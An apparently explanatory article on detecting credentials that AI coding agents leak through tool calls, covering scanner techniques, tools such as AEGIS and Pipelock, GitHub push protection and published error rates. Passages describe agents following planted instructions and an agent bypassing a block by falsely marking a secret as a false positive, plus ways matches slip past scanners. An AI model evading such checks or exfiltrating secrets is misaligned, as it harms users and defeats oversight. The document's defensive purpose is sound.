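The rule requires 36 letters or digits straight after the prefix, and the underscore after the app ID interrupts that run. A follow-up notice from GitHub (2026) recommends a replacement that also accepts dots, hyphens and underscores and sets no maximum length:

```
ghs_[A-Za-z0-9\.\-_]{36,}
```

A scanner with the old rule would miss the new tokens without raising an error, unless it also had a general rule for JWTs. Teams that write their own rules therefore need test tokens in each current format.

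### Checksums inside tokens

Some providers design their tokens so that scanners can recognise them. Before 2021, many GitHub tokens were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, indistinguishable from SHA hashes such as commit IDs. GitHub then introduced prefixes such as `ghp_` for personal access tokens. It chose the underscore because standard Base64 doesn't use it, so random Base64 text can't contain the prefix. GitHub expected the prefix alone to reduce the false positive rate to 0.5%.

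The last six characters of these tokens are a checksum, a value that anyone can calculate from the rest of the token. *keyhog-scanner 0.5.39*, a secret-scanning library, contains code that tests it in these steps:

1. Remove `ghp_` and confirm that 36 letters or digits remain.
2. Apply CRC32, a standard formula that reduces text to a 32-bit number, to the first 30 characters.
3. Write the result as six characters in Base62, which uses the digits and both cases of the alphabet.
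4. Compare those six characters with the end of the token.

A made-up token, such as `ghp_` followed by 36 random characters, has about a one in 57 billion chance of passing the checksum test. The scanner can run this test without sending the token to GitHub or anywhere else. A token that passes may no longer work, and only a validity check with GitHub can establish whether it does.

A checksum filters the matches that a pattern rule has already found, so it can't catch anything the rule misses. It also works only for formats that include one. If a log cuts off the end of a real token, the remaining part will fail the checksum test even though it contains most of the secret, and a scanner that discards every failed match will let it through.

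### Entropy

Entropy offers a way to look for credentials with no known format. It measures how evenly a string uses its characters, on the theory that random keys use many different characters about equally often. The formula is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For each distinct character, p is its share of the string. The sum runs over the distinct characters, and the result is in bits per character. A string that repeats one letter scores 0.

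AWS's example key ID, AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE, has 20 characters. The letter A occurs three times, the letters I, O, N and E occur twice each, and the other nine characters occur once:

```
A             1 × 3/20 × log2(20/3) = 0.41
I, O, N, E    4 × 2/20 × log2(20/2) = 1.33
nine others   9 × 1/20 × log2(20/1) = 1.94
                              total = 3.68
```

Pipelock's older documentation gives an entropy threshold of 4.5, which does not flag the key ID. No 20-character key ID could reach that threshold, because a string of that length scores at most log₂ 20, or 4.32, even when all its characters differ. A string needs at least 23 characters to exceed 4.5. The AWS secret has 40 characters and scores 4.66, so the same threshold flags it.

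A string's alphabet also limits its score. Hexadecimal uses only 16 characters, so a hexadecimal string can't score above 4 bits, whatever its length. With a threshold of 4.5, the check therefore skips commit IDs, which appear in many harmless URLs, but it also misses any API key in hexadecimal. For this reason, the scanner *detect-secrets* has separate thresholds for Base64 and hexadecimal strings.

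Lowering the threshold catches shorter keys but also ordinary text. The harmless search "payment error 401 invalid key" scores 3.98 as a whole, more than the AWS key ID. Scanners therefore have to measure individual words or segments, and most also require other evidence. GitGuardian's generic rule uses a threshold of only 3, but it also requires a suspicious name, at least 16 characters and at least two digits. It rejects values that contain terms such as "test" or "example", which should reduce alerts from dummy keys.

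Some scanners use a language model's tokenizer, which splits text into long tokens for common words and short ones for unfamiliar strings. *Rare Not Random*, a blog post by the maintainer of the scanner Betterleaks, divides a string's length by its number of tokens and treats anything below 2.5 characters per token as a possible secret. A made-up 24-character GitHub credential splits into 22 tokens, or about 1.1 characters per token, while "Hello World" splits into two, or 5.5.

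On CredData, a collection of labelled strings from code repositories, this test kept 98.6% of the real secrets, compared with 70.4% for an entropy cutoff of 3.5. The author chose the 2.5 cutoff after looking at the same data, so the comparison probably favours the new test. Both tests also ran on strings that the data set had already picked out, which is easier than finding those strings in a tool call. The new test improves most on short passwords. The password "mcjrx4" has only six characters, so its entropy can't exceed 2.58 bits and the entropy test misses it, but it splits into four tokens, which puts it well below the new test's 2.5 cutoff. The new test still misses passwords such as "password123" because they resemble ordinary language.

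### Comparison with known secrets

A scanner that has a list of the secrets on the machine can search each outgoing string for those exact values instead of guessing. Of the four tests in the table, only this one can find the database password without a rule for its field name, and it works equally well in a search query, which has no field names.

Pipelock's older documentation says the list comes from environment variables and an optional file with one secret per line. Pipelock searches for the values as written and in some common encodings. It includes an environment variable only if its value has at least 16 characters and an entropy above 3.0. Without such limits, the setting `REGION=eu-west` would make the scanner flag every request that contains "eu-west". The limits would exclude a real password of 12 characters but include the placeholder "EXAMPLE-PASSWORD", which has exactly 16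 characters and an entropy of 3.5.

The list also misses any credential that wasn't in the environment when the scanner started, such as a token that an agent creates during a session or one that a deployment script fetches from a password vault and prints. Some environment variables have long values that aren't secret, such as a project's web address, and the scanner will flag those unless someone excludes them.

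The scanner also needs access to every secret on its list, which conflicts with another part of Pipelock's design. Pipelock's documentation recommends running the agent with the secrets but no direct network access, and the proxy with network access but none of the agent's secrets. The proxy then can't read the agent's environment variables, so it has no secrets to compare with requests unless an administrator provides a list. The scanner could store hashes instead of the secrets, but it would then have to isolate the exact value in a request before hashing it. With a plain copy of the secret, it can search for a match anywhere in a longer string.

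### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier uses the text around a value to judge whether it is a credential. In principle, it can recognise that "the staging login is bluebird42" contains a password, even though the value has no prefix, little entropy and no formal field name.

The check can use OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that labels spans of text in eight categories, one of which covers API keys, passwords and other credentials (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*). It reads the text on both sides of each token, assigns probabilities to the possible labels and then chooses a consistent sequence of labels, so that it doesn't split one password into several pieces. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, and it can run on a laptop, so the text doesn't have to leave the machine.

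Privacy Filter's training data included real and fake secrets, and its credential label is not supposed to cover placeholders, but de Bourcy and colleagues warn that the model may still flag hashes, sample credentials and other harmless random-looking strings. It may also miss new credential formats, tokens specific to one project and secrets split up by surrounding syntax. A classifier therefore shares some of the weaknesses of pattern rules. Its mistakes are also harder to correct, because changing what Privacy Filter counts as a secret requires further training, while an administrator can edit a pattern rule in a minute.

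Speed matters when the scanner runs on every call. In the model card's example, Privacy Filter takes 65 milliseconds to process a seven-word sentence. That is much less than the seconds a coding agent often spends on one step, but much more than a handful of regular expressions would take.

A classifier can also review the matches from pattern rules. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues tested this in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025). They used SecretBench, a data set of 97,479 possible secrets that 761 regular expressions had found in 818 GitHub repositories. Human reviewers had confirmed only 15,084 of them, or 15%. Rahman and colleagues gave language models each candidate with 200 characters of surrounding code and asked whether it was a secret. After further training on this data, the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1 reached an F1 score of 0.985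 out of 1. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of secrets found.

The result suggests that context removes most of the false matches that broad rules produce in source code. This may not carry over to outgoing calls, because a search query often has fewer than 200 characters and so gives the classifier less context. The classifier also never receives a credential that the regular expressions missed.

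### Turning matches into a decision

Some scanners add up the evidence and compare the total with a threshold. grith's documentation works through a request that sends AWS's example key to an unfamiliar numeric address:

| Evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| The request sends data | 1.0 |
| A broad secret scan finds an AWS key ID | 5.0 |
| The destination is unknown | 3.5 |
| The outbound credential check finds the same key | 5.0 |
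| Total | 14.5 |

grith denies the call. It counts the key twice on purpose, because a secret in an outgoing request is more serious than the same secret in a local command. At the default setting, the outbound check's 5 points alone would send the call to a person for review. An administrator can raise its score to 9, which denies the call without any other evidence, or lower it to 1, which lets the call proceed.

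The name of that lowest setting, `redact_and_allow`, is misleading. grith's documentation says the setting masks the secret in the user interface and allows the call. The documentation doesn't mention removing the secret from the request, so anyone who chooses this setting should test what the destination receives.

Pipelock's current core rules block a recognised provider's credential unless the request is going to the service that issued it and carries the credential in a permitted place. This allows legitimate uses, such as sending a payment service's key to that service. To apply this exception, the scanner must identify the type of key and its proper destination. Prefix rules usually provide that information, but a high entropy score doesn't.

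### AEGIS, a scanner for all tool calls

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a complete open-source system that follows the same sequence of extraction, matching and decision. The system modifies the software libraries that programs use to call language models. When a reply contains a tool call, AEGIS pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate checking service. It supports 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go, but it can't check requests that bypass the modified libraries.

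The service first extracts all string values, down to 32 levels of nesting and up to 10,000 strings. These limits stop a very large argument from tying up the scanner. AEGIS treats a call that exceeds them as suspicious instead of ignoring the unread part. The paper describes extracting values but not field names.

AEGIS then compares the strings with 22 patterns in seven categories. Most of the patterns concern dangerous commands rather than leaks:

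| Category | Patterns | Test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (hostile database commands) | 7 | 11 |
| Path traversal (escaping a permitted folder) | 4 | 7 |
| Shell injection | 4 | 8 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 11 |
| Sensitive files | 2 | 6 |
| Data exfiltration | 1 | 2 |
| Leaks of personal data, including API keys | 1 | None |
| Deep nesting | None (the extractor handles it) | 3 |

Finally, AEGIS checks the call against the administrator's policies and returns a verdict of allow, block or pending. If the verdict is pending, the agent pauses for up to five minutes for a person to approve or reject the call.

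AEGIS blocked all 48 test attacks. The nesting tests support the design of the extractor, which found hostile strings at depths of 9 and 20 and treated one at depth 50 as suspicious because it exceeded the limit. But the test gives little evidence about credentials. Only two attacks involved data exfiltration, and the rule for that category looks for more than 5 KB of data going to an outside address, which is far larger than a stolen API key. The personal-data pattern covers API keys, but it has no test category of its own.

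That pattern covers 11 types of data, and the paper prints the regular expressions for six of them. None of the six matches any of the three credentials in the bug report, though the unprinted rule for API keys might match the AWS key ID. The paper is also unclear about what AEGIS would do after a match. In one example, AEGIS finds personal data in an email and returns "pending", but the accompanying text describes the request as allowed. One of the items it flags in that email is the recipient's address, which every email needs.

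Yuan and colleagues also ran 500 harmless calls, including database queries, file reads and API requests. AEGIS wrongly flagged six, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries containing OR, which one of the SQL rules treats as a sign of attack. The credential patterns therefore caused no false positives in this sample. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many of the 500 calls contained hashes, IDs or dummy keys, the strings most likely to be mistaken for credentials.

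The check added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. These times include sending the call to the checking service, which ran on the same local set-up. Pattern matching therefore adds little to a step in which the model itself may take 1 to 30 seconds. A service on another continent would take longer to answer.

### Pipelock, a working open-source example

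Pipelock concentrates on network traffic. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes it as a single program of about 20 megabytes under the Apache 2.0 licence. Version 3.7.0 has 65 built-in patterns for credentials and financial data, and it runs them on URLs, headers, request bodies and MCP arguments. For a URL, the documentation gives this order:

1. Check the URL's length, structure and scheme.
2. Apply the lists of allowed and blocked sites, and reject private numeric addresses.
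3. Run the core credential rules, which users can't switch off, and then the configurable ones.
4. Measure the entropy of the path, query and subdomains.
5. Inspect any URLs inside the query parameters.
6. Look up the hostname and reject addresses inside the company's network.
7. Apply limits on the number of requests and the amount of data for each site.

The credential rules run before the DNS lookup, because the lookup can expose the hostname. The data limits cap how much an agent can send to one site, whatever the content, so unlike the other tests, they don't need to recognise a secret.

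The older documentation, which describes nine layers and 16 credential patterns, lists a default maximum URL length of 2,048 characters and a default limit of 60 requests a minute for each site, as well as the entropy threshold of 4.5. It puts the scanning time at about 25 microseconds per URL, a figure from Pipelock's own tests that excludes network delays.

Pipelock also detects the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets, which prefix and entropy tests miss because the phrases consist of ordinary English words. It looks for a run of words from the standard list for such phrases, then verifies the phrase's built-in checksum. A normal sentence is unlikely to meet both conditions.

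For MCP calls, Pipelock can replace a secret with a placeholder that shows the secret's type. If Pipelock found all three credentials in the bug report, the redacted report would still contain a usable description of the failed deployment.

The preset determines whether a match stops the request. The general-purpose preset, "balanced", only warns about ordinary matches, although the core credential rules can still block a request. The preset for unattended Claude Code sessions blocks matching requests. Waldrep acknowledges in *Every protocol your agent speaks, scanned* that credential scanning catches known formats and that an unusual encoding can get past it. Pipelock's "strict" mode limits where a missed secret can go by allowing requests only to approved sites, which prevents ordinary web browsing. A secret can still reach an approved site if the scanner doesn't recognise it.

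## What has been taken from GitHub's push protection, and what does not carry over?

GitHub's push protection was blocking credentials in code uploads before GitHub had any tool calls to check. A developer saves changes as commits on their own machine, then uploads them to GitHub in a push. Push protection scans the commits as they arrive and rejects the push if it finds a recognised secret, so the secret never enters the repository's history. The feature launched in beta in April 2022 and had prevented 17,000 potential leaks by its general release in May 2023, according to GitHub's *Push protection is generally available, and free for all public repositories* (2023). In 2024 GitHub turned it on by default for public repositories, where GitHub says it has since blocked millions of secrets.

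In August 2025 GitHub extended push protection's check to tool calls. A push and a tool call both send text off the developer's machine, but push protection is workable largely because of what happens before and after a push.

### Which secrets block a push

Push protection is the part of GitHub's secret scanning that blocks a push when it detects a credential. Secret scanning also searches text already in a repository and raises alerts for people to review later. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 provider patterns, each for a credential from a particular company, and most of them can block a push. Secret scanning also uses generic patterns for private keys and database connection strings, and an AI model to detect passwords.

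GitHub blocks only the most recent versions of tokens that it can identify with confidence, because a false block stops someone's work, while a false alert can be reviewed later. Older token formats are more likely to match harmless strings, so a live token in an old format can pass the push check and raise an alert only afterwards. GitHub also estimates how precise its generic patterns are. It rates the patterns for private keys and database connection strings as high, and the pattern for bearer tokens, which programs send in web request headers, as medium.

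Suppose a developer commits the settings from the earlier bug report, with live values in place of the dummies. GitHub has a blocking pattern for the AWS key ID and its secret. The database password is on its own rather than in a connection string, so it has no recognisable format. In October, GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) announced a way to block such passwords using a model that reads the surrounding code. The blocking version was in private preview, and an administrator has to turn it on.

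Organisations can also change which patterns block a push. GitHub chose all of them itself until June 2025, when it let organisations choose as a preview (GitHub, *Configuring which secret scanning patterns are included in push protection*, 2025). The general release followed in August (GitHub, *Secret scanning*, 2025). For each pattern, administrators can see the number of alerts, how often people closed them as false positives and how often they bypassed a block. The choice applies to a whole organisation or enterprise, so a team can't stop a pattern from blocking pushes to just one repository full of test data.

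### What the developer sees, and how a bypass works

When GitHub blocks a push, the developer sees the rejection in the terminal. The sample message in Microsoft's training unit *Examine GitHub Push Protection* gives the file, the line number, the type of secret (a Stripe API key) and the first characters of the key. It then offers a choice between removing the secret and requesting a bypass. GitHub lists at most five secrets at a time. Deleting the key from the latest version of the file isn't enough if an earlier commit in the same push contains it, so the developer may have to rewrite that commit too.

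By default, anyone with write access to the repository can bypass the block by choosing one of three reasons. GitHub's *What is push protection?* gives the result of each:

| Reason | Alert that GitHub creates |
|---|---|
| It's used in tests | Closed, marked "used in tests" |
| It's a false positive | Closed, marked "false positive" |
| I'll fix it later | Open |

GitHub also adds the bypass to the audit log and emails the owners, security managers and any administrators who are watching the repository. The email includes the reason for the bypass and a link to the secret. All of this requires push protection to be enabled on the repository itself, which needs a paid licence for private code. Every GitHub account also has a personal version, on by default, that covers pushes to public repositories. Bypassing the personal version creates no alert unless the repository's own push protection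 is also enabled.

An organisation can require contributors to get approval before bypassing push protection. GitHub's *Bypass requests for push protection* explains that a contributor submits a request, which expires if designated reviewers don't decide within seven days. Reviewers see who tried to push, when, to which repository, and the commit and file involved. GitHub keeps any comment they add in the request's timeline. An organisation can also let a program review the requests, or exempt trusted people and programs from push protection.

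### Moving the check to tool calls

GitHub runs a remote MCP server that agents use to open issues, edit files and create pull requests. Since August 2025, this server has scanned the inputs of every tool call that involves a public repository. If an agent tries to file the bug report containing a live AWS key, GitHub blocks the call by default and returns the details with a link to bypass the block. The agent can remove the key and try again, or the user can decide that the key is safe to send.

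According to the announcement, users who have opted out of push protection for their account can't bypass these blocks, so opting out makes this check stricter. Under the slightly different rule in GitHub's documentation, the bypass option appears if either the account or the repository has push protection.

When GitHub (2025) announced the general release of its remote MCP server in September, it listed support for private repositories as "coming soon". GitHub's MCP documentation now includes private repositories covered by GitHub Advanced Security, its paid security package, even if push protection is off in the repository's own settings. However, GitHub's general explanation of push protection still lists the MCP check as "public repositories only". A company that relies on the check for private code should test it with a revoked token.

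GitHub names three things that the feature won't stop. An agent can still leak private data that isn't a credential, for example by pasting a private algorithm into a public issue. The feature also doesn't cover what the model does outside tool calls, such as including a password in its reply to the user. Finally, it doesn't cover channels that GitHub doesn't scan, so a bug report containing a credential can go unchecked to another company's issue tracker. GitHub recommends giving agents tokens with as few permissions as possible and replacing credentials regularly, which limits the damage from a leak that the scanner misses.

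### Scans that run only on request

GitHub's MCP server also has a separate tool, `run_secret_scanning`, that is easy to confuse with the automatic block. GitHub released it as a preview in March 2026 and made it generally available in May. When the user asks for a scan, or the agent decides to run one, the agent sends code to GitHub's scanning engine and gets back the type and location of each secret. The tool is meant for checking changes before a commit.

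| | Automatic block | `run_secret_scanning` |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | On every covered call to the remote server | When the user or agent asks |
| What it scans | The inputs of the call | Code that the agent submits |
| What happens after a match | GitHub blocks the call | The agent receives a list of findings |
| Set-up | On by default | The user must add the tool to the MCP configuration |

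GitHub leaves `run_secret_scanning` out of its default toolsets. Enabling the `secret_protection` toolset doesn't enable it, because the tool belongs to a different toolset and needs its own entry. Findings appear only in the current session, and GitHub doesn't save them as alerts. If the agent ignores a finding, the security team has no saved alert to find.

GitHub is also unclear about which settings the tool follows. GitHub promised in its May announcement that detection would be consistent with choices made "at the repository or organization level", but its documentation gives only the organisation's settings and rules out the repository's.

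GitHub's Copilot assistant added a newer on-request scan on 17 November 2026. According to *ИИ пишет код, ИИ за собой подтирает* (Antipov, 2026), Copilot's security-review agent can now combine more than 500 secret patterns with the model for unstructured passwords. A developer or a coding agent can start the review, but the secret checks are off until someone enables them. When the repository has the option on, Copilot's separate pull request review can scan the added lines even if nobody ran the earlier check.

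These scans can help remove credentials from code before a push, but they give little protection against leaks through outgoing requests. An agent following a planted instruction has no reason to ask for a scan first. Even a careful agent may scan its code changes and then paste into a web search a key from a log that the scan didn't cover.

### Rare pushes and frequent calls

A rule whose false positives are merely irritating on pushes can make an agent hard to use, because an agent may make dozens of tool calls to produce work that a developer would usually push once. Suppose the check wrongly blocks one item in 200. A developer who pushes five times a day would have a push wrongly blocked about every 40 days, while an agent that makes 200 outbound calls a day would have a call wrongly blocked about once a day. These figures are invented, and the real rates would differ, partly because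 a push usually contains more text than a call.

Checking every outbound call instead of every push would also increase cost and waiting time. GitHub plans to charge credits for its model-based push check even when it blocks nothing, and a company that applied similar pricing to each call would pay far more often. A commit can sit safely on a laptop during a seven-day review, but an agent halfway through a task can't wait that long for permission to fetch a page. AEGIS, described earlier, pauses for up to five minutes, which is more realistic but requires someone to be available.

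The two actions also leave different records. The repository keeps every commit with its author, date and exact contents. A web search may leave only a line in a session transcript on one laptop, or nothing if the agent software doesn't save transcripts. The tool-call scanner therefore has to write its own record, including the tool, the destination, the field that contained the match and the type of credential.

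That record shouldn't contain the credential itself. When GitHub cleaned up secrets in its own repositories and support systems, its teams had to redact values before passing reports to each other and take care not to open new issues containing the secrets they were trying to remove.

### Credentials that belong in the request

Source code can read a password from an environment variable or a vault, so developers almost never need to commit a live credential. The rule against committing credentials therefore held, even though fake ones often need to be committed. During the same clean-up, GitHub found more than 20,000 secrets. About 18,000 of them came from five repositories and were all inactive, mostly because GitHub tests its scanner on realistic dummies.

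Outbound requests break that rule every day. GitHub gives an example from the clean-up, in which a script tests whether a token still works by sending it to GitHub's API in a request header. A scanner that applied the push rule would block this request, along with most calls to payment services, cloud providers and private package registries.

GitHub lets a developer bypass push protection by calling a secret test data, a false positive or a problem to fix later. None of these reasons covers a live key being sent to the service that issued it, where the detection is correct but nothing is leaking. Unlike push protection, an outbound scanner needs an exception for that case, like the one in Pipelock's core rules.

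GitHub's MCP server mostly avoids this difficulty. The agent software authenticates to the server separately from the call's arguments, and an issue title or a file's contents rarely needs a working key. The calls that GitHub checks therefore resemble pushes more than most outbound requests do. GitHub's experience supports blocking credentials in text that will end up in a repository, but it doesn't show how well the same rule would work on requests to a payment service.

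### An agent reads the warning

A push warning is designed for a developer who may have information the scanner lacks, such as that the string is test data or that a colleague replaced the key last week. An agent has only its context, which may not contain either fact and may contain a planted instruction to finish the job no matter what.

GitHub has made the reply what it calls "agent-usable". A useful reply for an agent gives the field and the type of credential, so that the model can remove the value and keep the rest of the report. The reply should not include the value itself. Microsoft's sample push warning prints the beginning of the key, which helps a person find it but puts part of the secret into the context of any agent that runs the push.

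Bypassing needs more care because an agent that works through the developer's account has the developer's write access, which is all GitHub requires to bypass a push block on an ordinary repository. If the agent can also choose the reason, it can record a match as a false positive when no person has looked at it. The company should make approval depend on something outside the agent's control, such as a confirmation in a separate application. An automatic reviewer can reasonably approve known test keys, but only if the agent can't change the reviewer or its settings.

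### Finding a leak afterwards

When push protection misses a secret in a commit, GitHub has several more chances to find it. Ordinary secret scanning can raise an alert. GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) announced a rule in September that prevents a pull request from merging until someone resolves the alerts it introduced. Companies can use this rule for generic patterns that they consider too noisy to block at the push. In November, GitHub (2026) began scanning the logs of automated workflows after each run. GitHub also notifies some companies directly when it finds their credentials.

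Better detectors can also scan old commits, which remain available. Some of GitHub's own 20,000 secrets dated from years when it had no scanner, and the company took nine months to close every alert. It generally refused to delete unused repositories because their history would help investigators if someone had already used a leaked key.

Someone may copy a key from a public repository within seconds, and deleting the commit doesn't retrieve the copy, so GitHub tells developers to revoke real secrets that they have exposed. A key that an agent has sent to a stranger's server also needs to be revoked, but the company can do that only if it knows about the leak. It can't rescan the server as it could a repository, and it may have no copy of the request.

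The case for copying GitHub's choice of blocking patterns is weaker for an outbound scanner. GitHub can let a doubtful match through a push because a later scan may catch it. If an outbound scanner lets one through and keeps no record, there is nothing to scan later. The scanner therefore has to block more doubtful matches, refer them to a person, or restrict where unscanned text can go. Each option interrupts more legitimate work than GitHub's policy does on pushes.

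### What to keep and what to redesign

The detectors transfer most easily, because a GitHub token has the same prefix in a commit, a bug report and a URL. GitHub already uses its detectors on command-line pushes, web edits, API requests and MCP inputs. Detection that relies on surrounding code transfers less well, since a search query has no surrounding code.

Blocking by default is also worth keeping, at least when a clearly recognised credential is headed to a service that shouldn't receive it. GitHub enforces its MCP block even where the repository's own push protection is off, so a developer doesn't have to foresee the leak and configure a check for it. Recorded bypasses also show which patterns people override most often, and an administrator can use those rates to correct a bad rule, as GitHub's customers do.

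Two of GitHub's exceptions would be unsafe for outbound tool calls. GitHub doesn't block a secret if the repository already has an alert for it. That is sensible for a push, which adds little new exposure, but a tool call may send the secret to someone new. GitHub also scans a push afterwards if the first scan times out. An outbound scanner should hold the call until the scan finishes, because once the request has left, the company can only use the scan to identify which credential to replace.

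Bypass approvals need the most redesign. An approved bypass on GitHub lets the commit into one repository, whose members and visibility the company controls. For a tool call, an approval should cover one credential, one destination and a limited time. An agent allowed to send a payment key to the payment service for an afternoon of testing would then not be allowed to put the same key into a bug report.

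## How often is the check wrong, and what should follow a block?

A credential scanner can flag a harmless call, which is a false positive, or let a real credential through, which is a false negative. Researchers summarise these errors with two ratios:

```
precision = correct alarms / all alarms
recall    = credentials found / all credentials present
```

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 calls contain a credential, and that a scanner flags 25 calls, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless calls that it flags, is 10/980, or about 1%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 1% rate even though 40% of the scanner's flags are wrong.

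Broader rules usually raise recall and lower precision, but they catch nothing if false positives lead developers to switch the detector off. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) argues for balancing recall and precision because too many false positives make a detector impractical for developers.

### Nine scanners in 2023

Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, ran nine scanners on the 818 GitHub repositories in SecretBench, the data set that Rahman and colleagues later used. These are the results for five of them:

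| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's secret scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 1% | 67% |

No scanner did well on both precision and recall. GitHub's scanner had a higher share of correct alerts than any other, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the secrets. SpectralOps found two-thirds of the secrets but raised 1.5 million alerts.

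In the recall column, a secret counts as found if the scanner reported it anywhere in the repository. Basak and colleagues also used a stricter measure that required the right commit, file and line. Gitleaks still reached 86% on that measure, but TruffleHog fell to 31% and GitHub's scanner to 3%. An outbound check has to catch the particular copy of a key that is leaving, so the recall column probably overstates how well these scanners would do that job.

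Many false positives came from generic patterns that accepted any name ending in "key" or "token", including placeholders such as "testkey". Entropy tests caused others, because a harmless phrase like "ThisIsAReallyLongString" has almost the same entropy as a random-looking key. Some scanners also reported commit IDs as secrets. Scanners missed secrets because of faulty patterns, missing rules and skipped file types. For example, ggshield did not scan HTML files at the time.

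These results are mainly of historical interest, because every scanner in the table has since changed. The data set is also biased, because it contains only secrets that its creators' regular expressions matched. Passwords make up only 1% of the real secrets. Of the 60 distinct passwords, GitHub's scanner found 23% and ggshield 15%.

### Newer tests on code

Two papers from 2026 test scanners on credentials in the JavaScript that web applications send to browsers. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) ran nine scanners on 194 credentials from one organisation. TruffleHog found 71 with eight false positives (89.9% precision, 36.6% recall). SecretFinder found 63 but raised 1,402 false positives, because its broad patterns also matched build fingerprints and internal IDs. Gorijala's own scanner, SecretSifter, found 151 with 24 false positives (86.3% precision, 77.8% recall).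 All nine scanners missed the same 27 credentials.

TruffleHog reached its figure only after Gorijala added six rules for credential types that were common in the data. On a subset of 129 credentials, these rules raised its recall from 7.0% to 49.6%. Even with them, TruffleHog found none of the 54 subscription keys for Microsoft's Azure API Management service, the largest group in the test. A scanner's recall at a company therefore depends heavily on whether someone has written rules for the credentials that company uses.

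The newer paper, *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026), reports 79.8% recall and 86.8% precision for the scanner on 198 values. Of these, 40 are identifiers that aren't secrets on their own, and Gorijala has not recalculated the results without them. Another 37 are encrypted settings that no other scanner detected in its default configuration. The data come from a single security engagement, and Gorijala wrote both the test and the winning scanner, so other companies should not expect the same figures.

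The choice of test material can even reverse a ranking. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, compared Gitleaks, TruffleHog and a 43-rule scanner of her own on 400 made-up credentials and 700 harmless strings. Her scanner found every credential but was the only one with false positives, 17 in all. On 292,527 lines of real code from four projects, it had the fewest:

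| Scanner | False positives per 1,000 lines | Total, without Mishra's own project |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra's scanner | 0.034 | 10 |
| Gitleaks | 0.208 | 12 |
| TruffleHog | 0.233 | 27 |

Mishra's own repository is full of imitation credentials, which only her scanner is set to skip. Without that repository, her scanner and Gitleaks score nearly the same. She also declines to rank the three scanners by recall, because each found either all 40 examples of a credential type or none. The 400 credentials therefore amount to only ten independent results, too few for a statistically significant difference.

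Mishra's test also placed the same credentials in different surroundings. Gitleaks missed some because of the text directly after them, while Mishra's scanner missed or mislabelled some because of how the credential itself ended. The projects' own tests had revealed neither fault, because nearly all their samples had the same kind of ending and position. Teams should therefore test an outbound scanner with dummy credentials in URLs, JSON fields and plain sentences. TruffleHog handled these variations consistently, but some of its detectors look for related credentials together. It detected 83% of the credentials it supports in a realistic settings file, but 67% when each was alone in a file, which is usually closer to a search query.

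Language models can do better on code, where they have context to read. *Argus* (2025) describes a system in which several model agents work together to examine a candidate secret, the file around it and references to it elsewhere in the project. The system reached 96.4% precision and 94.6% recall.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter shows how much a classifier depends on context. On code files from CredData, de Bourcy and colleagues measured a recall of 96.5% and a precision of 74.7%, counting the small pieces of text that the model labels. They also tried short made-up sentences, with these results for secrets:

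| Position of the clue (such as "my password is") | Recall |
|---|---|
| Before the secret | 70.8% |
| After the secret | 41.6% |
| No clue | 36.1% |

Precision was at least 98.7% in all three cases. On short text the classifier rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed many secrets. A search query can look much like this short text, so the classifier's result on code files is a poor guide to how it would perform on queries.

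These studies used repositories, web code or invented text, not tool calls. A team can use their figures to help choose which scanners to try, but not to predict how often a scanner will interrupt an agent.

### Rare leaks and false alarms

The precision of an outbound check also depends on how common leaks are. Take a hypothetical agent that makes 10,000 outbound calls, one of which leaks a credential. Suppose the check misses nothing and wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless calls, the rate that AEGIS had across all its rules:

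```
real leaks flagged                       1
harmless calls flagged   1.2% × 9,999 = 120
share of alarms correct        1 / 121 = 0.8%
```

Only one call in 10,000 leaks a credential, so more than 99% of the alarms are false even though the check classifies nearly 99% of all calls correctly. Recall is already perfect, so it can't be improved. If one call in 100 leaked a credential, 46% of the same check's alarms would be correct. At the current leak rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be correct.

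Nobody has published the real leak rate for tool calls, but Uber has reported on a scanner in daily use with coding agents. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hook for Cursor and Claude Code that searches developers' prompts using patterns and an entropy threshold, and blocks a prompt if it finds a credential. Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, it flagged 212 distinct strings, of which 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%.

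That is far better than in the hypothetical example because there were only six false positives in at least 200,000 sessions, or at most 0.003%. However, the six are distinct strings, so a harmless string that blocked fifty prompts would be counted once. The team doesn't report recall because nobody knows how many credentials the hook missed. The hook checks what people type, and an agent may put more hashes, IDs and log extracts into a tool call than a person puts into a prompt. The result shows that a narrow set of rules can be precise in real use, but it doesn't give the error rate for a check on tool arguments.

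### Validity checks and GitGuardian's change

A scanner can reduce false alarms by sending the provider a harmless request with a detected credential and checking from the reply whether the credential still works. GitGuardian's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the company prefers HEAD requests, which return no content, and uses GET requests when it has to. The company also chooses addresses that don't return personal information. Datadog follows a similar rule for its own scanner.

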